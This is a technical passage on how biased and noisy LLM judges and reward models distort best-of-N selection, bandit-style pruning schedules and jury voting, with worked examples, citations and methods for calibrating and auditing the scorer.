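In World 1, A wins only when noise outweighs the bias, so averaging out the noise makes A less likely to win. With the milder bias, averaging makes A more likely to win.

An efficient schedule gives the finalists more ratings, so it is more likely to choose the one with the higher expected rating, even if that lead comes from bias. Suppose the running example also includes six weak candidates, each with true quality 0.50 and no bias, and the budget is still 96 evaluations. In World 1, uniform allocation gives each candidate 12 ratings and chooses A about 36% of the time. Sequential halving gives each finalist 28 ratings and chooses A about 29% of the time. With the milder bias, switching from uniform allocation to halving raises A's chances from 64% to 71%.

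A system that answers many questions will meet both cases, and its accuracy can rise and then fall as it collects more ratings per candidate. Suppose each question has two candidates. On 80% of questions the scorer ranks them correctly, with a proxy gap of 0.20, and on the other 20% it ranks them in the wrong order, with a proxy gap of 0.03. The system then picks the better candidate 70% of the time with one rating each, 82% with four and 87% with sixteen. Accuracy falls to 84% with 64 ratings and 81% with 256, and approaches 80% as ratings increase further. Sixteen ratings are enough to get nearly all of the correctly ranked questions right. Beyond that, extra ratings mainly remove the random errors that had led the system to the better candidate on the other 20%.

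Such a peak depends on the reversed pairs having the smaller proxy gaps. Swapping the two gaps in the example would make accuracy keep rising toward 80%. The judge that Kwok and colleagues tested on command-line tasks was slightly more accurate with sixteen evaluations than with one. A designer can look for a peak by plotting accuracy against the number of ratings, using questions with known answers.

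### Stopping with false certainty

A fixed-confidence rule keeps sampling until its confidence intervals separate, so noise is unlikely to make it choose A. In World 1, successive elimination with δ = 5% and narrower intervals suited to normal noise with a known standard deviation of 0.2 typically drops A after about 8,200 ratings of each candidate. By then each interval extends only about 0.015 on either side of the average. B's interval runs from roughly 0.765 to 0.795, although its true quality is 0.70, and A's runs from roughly 0.735 to 0.765, although its true quality is 0.80.

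The theorem still guarantees that the rule chooses the candidate the proxy ranks highest at least 95% of the time. That candidate is B, so the rule errs at least 95% of the time, even though the designer set it to err at most 5% of the time. A stricter setting of δ = 0.1% makes this worse, because the rule then chooses B at least 99.9% of the time.

The length of a run doesn't reliably indicate bias. With an unbiased scorer, the rule would stop after about 570 ratings of each candidate, so the run in World 1 is unusually long. But if the judge overrated B by 0.25 instead of 0.08, the rule would drop A after only about 120 ratings. LUCB can return to a candidate that had unlucky early ratings, but it is no safer here because A's low average comes from bias, so further ratings of A would also be low.

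### Corrupted rewards

Several branches of bandit theory allow for rewards that are wrong in some systematic or even malicious way. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a model for problems such as click fraud and fake reviews. An adversary can alter rewards before the algorithm sees them, and the guarantees depend on the total amount of alteration, C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, define it as

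C = Σₜ maxᵢ |altered reward of i − original reward of i|

where the sum runs over all T pulls. A scorer whose largest bias is L adds L to this sum at every pull, so C = L·T. The theory is most useful when C is small compared with T, but with a constant bias, a larger budget brings proportionally more corruption.

Gupta and colleagues' BARBAR algorithm works in epochs of increasing length. It estimates each option's gap using only data from the previous epoch, then pulls that option about 1/gap² times in the next one. It never permanently eliminates an option, so a good option that corruption has made look bad can recover once the corruption ends. But a fixed bias never ends, so A would look just as bad in every epoch.

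The guarantee for BARBAR concerns regret, the total quality lost over all pulls. (Qian's comparison table lists it as a number of samples for finding the best arm, which is a different quantity.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most of order

K·C + Σ 1/Δᵢ

With C = L·T, the first term becomes K·L·T. In World 1 that is 2 × 0.08 × T, or 0.16T. Pulling B every time would lose only 0.10T, so the guarantee doesn't rule out choosing the wrong candidate forever.

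Gupta and colleagues analyze a closely related case. They note that if the adversary corrupts each round independently with probability η, the algorithm faces the same problem as if the means had moved by up to η, and their regret bound grows in proportion to ηT. They also show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and an adversary swaps the two rewards in half of the rounds, the algorithm can't tell the options apart, even if it knows C in advance.

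Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking*, study the final choice instead of regret. One version of their method resembles sequential halving, except that it chooses at random which surviving candidate to evaluate next. An adversary who knows the schedule then can't tell which candidate's rating to alter, and the method tolerates roughly K times as much corruption as ordinary halving. With a probability that approaches 1 as T grows, it returns a candidate whose shortfall from the best is at most

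8·C·⌈log₂K⌉ / T

where the brackets mean rounding up. Substituting C = L·T cancels T and leaves 8·L·⌈log₂K⌉. For eight candidates and L = 0.08, the result is 1.92, which is wider than the whole scale. The direct argument gives 2L = 0.16 for ordinary halving once the noise has averaged out. The corruption bound is looser because it also covers an adversary who concentrates all the corruption in one decisive phase. Random ordering has no advantage against a judge that overrates B on every call.

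Zhong and colleagues also prove that once C/T exceeds 2Δ, no method can reliably identify the best option on every problem. The pair of worlds with biases of ±Δ/2 shows that reliable identification already fails at C/T = Δ/2.

Corruption theory is better suited to a limited number of faulty ratings. If a temporary software fault spoils ten rounds of scoring, C is at most 10 however long the system runs. For eight candidates, the shortfall is then at most 0.24 after 1,000 ratings and 0.024 after 10,000.

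*Best of both worlds* (2026) covers an even more hostile setting, in which an adversary may choose all the rewards. But it defines the best option as the one with the highest total reward. If a biased judge supplies the rewards, the option with the highest total from that judge counts as correct, so the guarantee again applies only to the proxy.

### Contaminated rewards

In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) assume that each measurement has some probability ε, below one half, of being replaced by an arbitrary value. Their example is a salary survey in which some people misread the question or convert currencies incorrectly. They look for the option with the highest median because a few absurd answers can change the mean a lot but usually change the median only slightly.

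This model suits a judge that usually works but occasionally gives full marks for no reason. If that happens on 10% of calls, the median of many ratings may barely change. For scores between 0 and 1, replacing a share ε of the ratings moves the mean by at most ε, so a designer who uses the mean can treat the fault as a bias with L = ε.

The median doesn't help with a fixed bias, because the bias affects every rating and not just a minority. For example, the wrong solution to the tournament problem has a median rating of 10.

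Altschuler and colleagues also study a more general problem that does cover fixed bias. In this version, even unlimited data reveal the quality of option i only to within a margin Uᵢ. The difficulty then depends on the effective gap

Δᵢ − (U* + Uᵢ)

where U* is the margin for the best option. If every margin equals L, the effective gap is Δᵢ − 2L. They prove that a lightly adapted form of successive elimination finds the best option with probability at least 1 − δ whenever all the effective gaps are positive. The number of evaluations is of order Σ 1/(Δᵢ − 2L)², apart from logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need to know L. This is good news for a designer whose candidates are far apart, but the theorem excludes gaps of 2L or less.

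Some faster methods, including exponential-gap elimination, don't extend to this general problem. They are allowed to drop the best option as long as a nearly equal one survives, and Altschuler and colleagues point out that the margins of error can add up over several such replacements. A fixed bias avoids this difficulty because every replacement happens on the same proxy scale, so the total loss is still at most 2L plus the method's tolerance.

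When the target is the mean, the data still only partly identify it. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) also find this in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, where they adapt successive elimination and a gap-based method to contaminated means.

### Misspecified models

Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021), in *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*, study errors in a formula that predicts quality. A designer might, for example, predict the quality of a response from its length and its number of steps. If the formula is linear but not quite right, then

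μᵢ = (linear prediction for i) + ηᵢ, with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

This resembles the equation for a biased score, but the error is in the designer's formula, not the measurements. The measurements average to true quality, so with enough of them an algorithm can detect that a prediction is wrong. But a biased judge's ratings average to mᵢ, so an algorithm that uses them to correct the formula will learn the proxy instead of true quality.

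The correction matters when measurements are sound. In one simulation by Réda and colleagues, with ten options and a deviation of 5, an algorithm that relied on the linear formula returned the wrong top three in 96% of runs, although its target error rate was 5%. LUCB, which does not use the formula, met the target but needed far more measurements than the methods that did. On a drug-repurposing problem, where the deviation was only about 0.02, using the formula cut the number of measurements about tenfold.

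Réda and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can't learn ε from the data and then use fewer measurements when the formula is accurate. The designer has to supply ε in advance, and the number of measurements depends on that value. When ε is large enough, using the formula doesn't reduce the number of measurements.

Similarly, the designer of an inference system can't determine L from the ratings. In World 1, B leads A by 0.03 in mean proxy score. That lead would prove that B is better if L were 0.01, but not if L is 0.08. The ratings are the same in both cases, so choosing a value for L requires measuring the true quality of at least some candidates.

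## Measuring the scorer's errors and auditing what was pruned

Measuring a scorer's errors requires a calibration set of a few hundred candidates that have both proxy scores and trusted evaluations, such as human audits or test results. The candidates should come from the model the system will use and answer the kinds of question it will handle. Scoring each candidate repeatedly gives an estimate of the noise, and comparing the scores with the trusted evaluations gives an estimate of the bias.

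### Noise

Measuring noise takes less effort because it requires no trusted labels. The designer scores each candidate several times with identical settings, computes the variance of its scores, and averages those variances over all candidates. The average can hide large differences. When Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times, judges gave the minority verdict on the median question in only 4% or 6% of trials, depending on the judge. But for each judge, that rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions.

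If noise varies this much, some candidates need more ratings than others. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, shows how to spread a fixed budget over judges with different prices and noise levels. Their estimator gives noisier ratings less weight, which reduces variance but does not remove any bias.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, shows how the two kinds of error compare in size. Twelve language-model judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Converted to standard deviations, the main differences between ratings of the same essay were:

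| Source of variation | Size in points | Effect on one judge's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge is overall | 64 | None |
| How the judge departs from the panel on a particular essay | 59 | Can reorder essays |
| Differences between repeated ratings | 43 | Averages out |

Averaging three ratings reduces the last figure to 25 points but does not change the 59 points. In Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". An error that all twelve judges make about an essay looks like a property of the essay, so the 59 points also understate the bias.

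Standard reliability coefficients can mislead in a similar way. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a coefficient of 0.52 suggests a mediocre judge, but an error-free scorer would get the same value on the same responses.

### Bias by type of candidate

With trusted labels, the designer can compute each candidate's error:

error of i = (average proxy score of i) − (trusted quality of i)

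and average it separately for long and short responses, plain and heavily formatted ones, first and second positions, and each source model. Suppose the mean error is +0.09 for long responses and +0.01 for short ones, so the judge favors length by 0.08. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each group contains 100 responses, the standard error of that difference is about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

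Grouping candidates by quality is harder. If the human labels are noisy, some of the highest-labeled responses will have been rated too high by chance, and the judge will seem to underrate them. Sunkavalli avoided this on four sets of English essays by grouping the essays by one human rater's scores and measuring the judges' error against a second rater's. All 11 judges tested still overrated weak essays relative to strong ones on two sets, but the pattern was absent or reversed on the other two. Overrating weak candidates shrinks the proxy gaps, so a schedule needs more ratings.

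Another way to measure bias is to change an irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tests eight judges this way: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases. On a benchmark of 419 deliberately difficult pairs, swapping the order of the responses changed 32.0% of the smallest model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. More accurate judges were much less sensitive to order, as stronger judges were to padding, but this result comes from one benchmark and only two model families. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for the first position, but there is no equally simple fix for length bias.

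Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to 12 types of bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, starting from 500 human-labelled pairs for each. They add an irrelevant cue, such as an invented citation, and use a strong model to discard pairs where this reverses the right answer. They then look only at pairs the judge originally got right, which separates bias from ordinary mistakes such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. For allocating compute, though, a mistake the judge repeats on every call is also bias. Trusted labels can reveal both kinds of error, while controlled edits find only the biases the designer thought to test.

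### Bias in unfinished responses

To see how the error changes as a response grows, the designer can score the same response at, say, a quarter, half and three quarters of its length, and again at the end. The error of a partial score then splits into two parts:

partial score − true quality = (partial score − final score) + (final score − true quality)

Published measurements mostly concern the first part. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation between partial and final rewards on 50 prompts rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a stable ranking after a third of the response. Both results show agreement with the scorer's own final score, so a scorer that overrates a wrong solution from beginning to end would still do well.

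Agreement with human preferences can be much worse when reward models score partial responses. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested seven ordinary reward models on pairs with a known preferred response. The models picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when they scored complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time at the halfway point (guessing would give 50%). Nikulkov then trained versions to predict the final score from every position. Early in a response, these versions underrated preferred answers and overrated rejected ones, and both errors shrank as the text progressed. A designer can plot the same errors by position, using a trusted measure of quality in place of the final score.

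### Why average accuracy is the wrong statistic

Developers often validate a judge with a single correlation or accuracy figure. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well such a figure predicts the judge's ability to select the best answer, using 5,000 prompts with four candidates each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from differences in answer quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt. Selecting the answer with the highest judge score captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

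Easy comparisons can inflate the figures further. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original candidates. In direct comparisons, the judge was right 66.3% of the time when the quality gap was small and 94.1% when it was large. A schedule's later rounds compare candidates that are close in quality, so the designer should measure accuracy separately for near ties.

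Accuracy also matters more at the top of the score range than elsewhere. If a scorer simply accepts or rejects candidates, and the system returns one that it accepted, the chance that the answer is correct is

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

where p is the share of correct candidates, α the share of wrong ones accepted, and β the share of correct ones rejected. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this as part of a formula for best-of-N accuracy. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct. A scorer with α = β = 5% is 95% accurate, and best-of-64 then returns a correct answer 68% of the time. A scorer with α = 1% and β = 41% is also 95% accurate, but best-of-64 succeeds 86% of the time. Rejecting many correct candidates does little harm here because the pool usually contains others.

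With finer scores, the winner comes from an even narrower range. The probability that all N candidates fall below a given score percentile u is u^N, so the winner of 64 comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the average correctness of the highest-scoring candidates with that of the whole pool in *Whether or Where?*. They examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per question. In six combinations, all involving programming, the top four responses were correct less often than the pool average. Average ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help almost as well as this comparison did, so it can still serve as a first check.

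### Estimating the bias bound

The designer can estimate L by averaging enough ratings per candidate to make noise small, subtracting the mean error that all candidates share, and checking how large the remaining errors get. If none of 300 held-out candidates has an absolute error above L, the designer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of similar candidates do.

A high score can come from high quality or from a large positive bias, so selection favors candidates with both. Suppose true quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. Only 5% of ordinary candidates have an absolute bias above 0.196, so the designer sets L to that value. But the highest-scoring of 64 candidates has an average bias of about 0.17, and roughly a third of such winners have a bias above L.

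The designer should run the complete selection procedure on questions with trusted evaluations, using the same number of candidates, N, and the same schedule as the real system, and measure the scorer's errors on the winners and close runners-up. A test with fewer candidates can miss errors that matter in the real system. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average quality of the result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the quality scale. If δ is 0.1%, the limit is 1.6% of the scale with 16 candidates and 63% with 1,000.

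L must also cover good candidates that the scorer underrates. These rarely appear among the winners, so the calibration set also needs some low-scoring candidates.

The typical change in score after an irrelevant edit is a smaller and more convenient number. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) re-scores edited copies of responses and computes the root-mean-square change, then uses it to limit how often such edits can move the final scores by more than a chosen amount. The paper avoids a worst-case bound because it would be too conservative. The guarantee covers the responses and edits tested, plus any other edits with effects no larger, and it concerns the stability of the scores, not their distance from true quality. Using the root-mean-square change as L could understate the bias.

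### What a jury can remove

Adding more judges can reduce bias if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's bias has standard deviation τ across candidates, and the biases of any two judges have correlation ρ. Averaging K judges gives a bias variance of

τ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from shared errors. With τ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.4, nine judges reduce the standard deviation of the bias only to 0.068, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.063. Nine judges with independent biases would reduce it to 0.033.

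Dividing τ² by that variance gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified how pairs of sentences relate, and the paper compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset the mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, and the panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member.

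More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4. Independence can't predict accuracy by itself. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

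The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different model families make less correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations and found error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on one dataset but a small difference in the opposite direction on another. Asking one model repeatedly helps least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated votes by Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 on the benchmark of difficult pairs. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

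That paper predicts jury accuracy with a beta-binomial model, in which the probability q that a vote is right varies by question. If votes are right 80% of the time on average and have a correlation of 0.5, q follows a Beta(0.8, 0.2) distribution. The majority vote of a three-member jury is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. The averages of q² and q³ are 0.72 and 0.672, so the jury is right 81.6% of the time.

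| Number of votes | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 5 | 94% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83% |

The designer can estimate ρ from the calibration set by recording which judges are wrong on each item. The same data help in choosing a second judge to review the first, because accuracy alone can be a poor guide. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that included a false hint about what most people had answered. Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time on its own, but only 40.0% after reading Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning. GPT-4o reached 88.7% as a reviewer on these questions. When the hint was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o's accuracy as a reviewer fell to 64.0%, slightly below that of Qwen2.5-72B without review.

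### Auditing pruned candidates

Ordinary logs can't show whether a schedule dropped the best candidate, because the system never finished the ones it pruned. The designer can find out by finishing a random sample:

1. Choose questions at random from real use, and one pruned candidate at random from each.
2. Finish the candidate with the original model and settings.
3. Run the trusted evaluation on it and on the winner, without telling human evaluators which is which.
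4. Record whether the pruned candidate is better and by how much, along with the round of the cut and the score gap at that point.

Suppose the designer audits one pruned candidate from each of 1,000 questions, and 30 of them beat the winner. That is a rate of 3%, give or take about one percentage point. If the schedule prunes seven candidates per question, an average of 0.21 of them are better than the winner. The share of questions on which the schedule dropped a better candidate could then be anywhere from 3% to 21%, depending on how concentrated the better candidates are in a few questions. Finishing all seven on a smaller sample of questions would narrow that range.

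*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) uses a different measure, the conditional false-prune rate, which is the share of still-promising branches that a verifier cuts. This rate measures how often the scorer misjudges good candidates, and it can be high even when pruning doesn't affect the final answer. In the tournament problem, a schedule could drop 44 of the 45 correct solutions and still return a correct one. The comparison with the winner measures how much pruning worsens the final answer.

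One completion per pruned candidate is enough to estimate the average loss from pruning, but judging whether a particular candidate should have been pruned takes several, because a weak beginning sometimes leads to a correct answer by luck. *PS-PPO* (2026) truncated answers to mathematics problems and had the model continue from each truncation point 32 times. Among the originally correct answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 16.9% had a success rate below 80% when restarted from the halfway point, and 7.1% did when restarted from three quarters of the way.

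The audit can't change an answer the system has already returned, but it can show that the schedule prunes candidates too early or too often. Trusted evaluations that help choose the final answer need their own share of the compute budget.

### Warning signs

The most important warning sign is a proxy score that rises with the budget while true quality stays flat or falls. The rise means little on its own, because adding candidates to a pool can't lower its highest score. Gui and colleagues found a clear case in which a reward model scored mathematics answers in a format that left out the question. Correctness peaked with 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. To detect this, the designer has to run trusted evaluations of the winners at several budgets.

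Another sign of scorer error is a growing gap between the system's accuracy and the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which draws on 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, reports that this gap often widens as N grows. The scorer then fails to pick an available correct answer on a larger share of questions. Correct responses also tended to score higher on average, even where wrong ones may have dominated the highest scores.

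Other signs are easier to monitor. If 40% of candidates but 80% of winners are long, the designer should check for length bias. Many ties for first place mean the system is choosing partly at random. In Landesberg's data, candidates tied for the top score in 99% of cases because the judge used only about 20 different values.

Changing the judge can also make earlier measurements obsolete. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted every time, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Re-scoring the same 20 essays after each change was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

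## Choosing how many candidates to generate

Best-of-N never prunes, so N alone determines how much scoring errors can affect the result. If noise is negligible, candidate i scores μᵢ + bᵢ, its quality plus its bias. A larger N gives more chances to find a high-quality candidate, but also more chances to find one with a large positive bias. The same applies when pruning some candidates and using the saved compute to generate others.

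### Two scorers

Suppose that quality and bias are independent across candidates and normally distributed around zero, with variances 1 and τ². Quality then accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + τ²) of the variance in scores, so a candidate with score s has an expected quality of s/(1 + τ²). The highest of N scores averages √(1 + τ²) times E[max of N], the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Multiplying the two gives

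expected quality of the winner = E[max of N] / √(1 + τ²)

The numerator grows roughly as √(2·ln N) and has no upper limit. A large τ slows the improvement but can't reverse it.

Suppose a scorer ranks 99% of responses perfectly but gives the top score to the other 1%, which are worthless. Best-of-N then returns a worthless response whenever at least one of the N candidates is worthless, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

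| N | Normal errors, τ = 1: expected quality of the winner | 1% defect: chance of a worthless winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 8 | 1.01 | 7.7% |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% |
| 512 | 2.15 | 99% |

With normal errors and τ = 1, half of the winner's score is bias on average, but the best of 512 candidates is still better than the best of 64. The scorer with the 1% defect rates nearly every response correctly, but at N = 512 it fails almost every time. Whether quality eventually falls therefore depends on how often very large overestimates occur and which responses receive them.

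### Why the tail matters

A very high score can come from a good response whose score has a moderate error or a bad response whose score has a larger one. Gui and colleagues prove that the relative likelihood of these two explanations determines what happens as the number of candidates, N, grows, provided that quality has an upper limit and the error doesn't depend on quality.

Suppose 30% of responses are correct, and each response's score is 1 if correct or 0 if wrong, plus a random error. To reach a score of 10, a wrong response needs an error of 10 and a correct one needs an error of 9. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error becomes relatively less likely as scores rise, so an extreme score almost certainly belongs to a correct response and accuracy approaches 100%. If errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose tails shrink exponentially, an error of 9 is e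 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as an error of 10, and this ratio stays the same at higher scores. The odds of correctness rise from 3:7 to about 8.2:7, and accuracy levels off at 54%. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, the two errors become almost equally likely at extreme scores, so a very high score is almost no evidence of correctness and accuracy returns to 30%.

Quality may not fall back to average until the number of candidates is very large. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that quality declined in every case with very heavy tails (Student's t with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A curve that rises up to the largest number tested therefore does not show what happens with more candidates.

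Even normally distributed errors can make the quality of the selected response decline as N grows, if the errors are larger for bad responses. The highest scores then increasingly come from the responses with the most variable errors, and best-of-N can end up worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where best-of-N declined, the scorer still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a formula for the point at which this starts to matter. Suppose correct responses have normally distributed scores with mean m_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones have a lower mean m_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at about

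N* = exp( (m_c − m_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, N* is about 260. Raising the larger standard deviation to 1.5 lowers N* to 7. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change the recommended N by a large factor.

The paper also proposes estimating N* without labels, by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and treating the group with the higher mean as the correct responses. This assumes that the scorer gives correct responses to that question higher scores on average than incorrect ones. If the judge in the tournament problem overrated all 67 solutions ending at 576 as much as it overrated the one tested, the method could label the wrong group as correct.

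Accuracy declines less often with real reward models than these examples might suggest. Even the mathematics failure that Gui and colleagues produced by leaving out the question seems to have come more from the unfamiliar input format than from the missing question. When they kept the usual question-and-answer format but masked the question, accuracy peaked at 96 candidates instead of 4, and the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

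### Coverage and the cost of a large N

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made it widely known that generating more candidates for best-of-N can eventually lower the quality of the chosen answer. They used one reward model's ratings as the measure of true quality, trained other reward models on its preferences, and selected answers with those. As the number of candidates grew, the first model's rating of the selected answer rose and then fell. Later researchers have studied how much of this loss a better selection method could avoid.

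In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study a designer who can draw N responses to a prompt and see each one's proxy score and its probability under the language model, but never its true quality. Compute is measured by N. The loss, or regret, is how far the returned response falls short, on average, of what a better policy, such as one that always answers correctly, would produce.

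The analysis depends on two quantities. One is ε², the scorer's mean squared error over the responses that the language model normally writes. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in bandit theory.) The other is coverage:

C = average of (probability under the better policy) / (probability under the language model)

where the average is over the better policy's responses. Despite its name, a high C means that the language model rarely writes the responses that the better policy would. If 5% of its responses are correct and the better policy writes only those, in the same proportions, every ratio is 1/0.05 and C is 20.

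Coverage matters because a small average error can hide in the responses that count. Take ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that ε² is 0.0004. If the whole error falls on the correct 5%, their mean squared error is 20 times as large, or 0.008, which is an error of about 0.09 on each. In general, the average error on the better policy's responses can be as large as √(C·ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the loss is at least

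¼·√(C·ε²)

For the example this is about 0.022. Drawing more responses can't reduce it, because scores and probabilities don't reveal where the errors are.

The same reasoning shows how best-of-N can go wrong. It can make a response at most N times as likely as the language model does, so the average error on its winners can reach √(N·ε²). There is also a risk that the pool contains nothing good. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is somewhat larger than C, the loss is at most of order

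C/N + √(N·ε²)

The bound is smallest near N = (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 20 and ε = 0.02, this gives N = 100, where each term equals 0.2. At N = 2,500, the error term reaches 1, which is the whole scale.

This critical N describes the worst case. With a real scorer, results may keep improving well past it, as they do in the example with normal errors. But for every sufficiently large N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which best-of-N loses about √(N·ε²). In their construction, the scorer gives high scores to bad responses so rare that only a large pool is likely to include one. The 1% defect works the same way. An error of 1 on 1% of responses makes ε² equal to 0.01, so the bound reaches 1, the whole reward scale, at N = 100, where the chance of selecting a worthless response is 63%.

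Even with the best N, the bound for best-of-N is of order (C·ε²)^(1/3), or 0.2 in the example, compared with 0.09 for √(C·ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot, in general, avoid this slower dependence on ε. Questions with right and wrong answers are an exception, because the ratio is 20 for every correct response and not just on average. The chance of drawing no correct response therefore falls exponentially with N, and about C·ln(1/ε), or 78, candidates are enough to bring best-of-N within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee.

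### Selecting less greedily

Best-of-N uses N both to find good responses and to set how strongly it trusts the scorer. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which adds a caution parameter β:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(score − λ, 0) equals β.
3. Give each response the weight max(score − λ, 0)/β, which is zero below the cutoff.
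4. Go through the responses in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The constant in step 4 is set so that a response with the highest possible score is always accepted. If the method accepts nothing, it returns one further random response. (In their experiments, Huang and colleagues fall back on best-of-N instead.)

Suppose 99% of responses have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining 1% are worthless but score 1. With β = 0.005, the cutoff is about 0.91 and the largest weight is about 18. Worthless responses get this weight because they have the top score, so they are about 18 times as likely to be returned as to be drawn, and the method returns one about 18% of the time. This rate is the same at N = 500 and N = 50,000, while best-of-N returns a worthless response 99% of the time at N = 512. Raising β to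 0.05 lowers the rate to about 6%, but it also lowers the cutoff to 0.69, so the method accepts more mediocre responses.

The cap on the weights is also what makes the guarantee independent of N. Once N is large enough for the method to accept something reliably, the loss is at most of order

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C makes the three terms equal, so the method matches the lower bound up to a constant. Ignoring logarithms, this takes on the order of √C/ε candidates, or about 220 in the example. The designer still has to estimate C and ε, or tune β on labeled questions. If quality starts out better than the bound, it can fall somewhat as N grows, but not below the bound.

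Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with N = 8,192. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single response, for the weakest of their four reward models (OASST) and one of the strongest (ArmoRM).

| Language model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
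| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |

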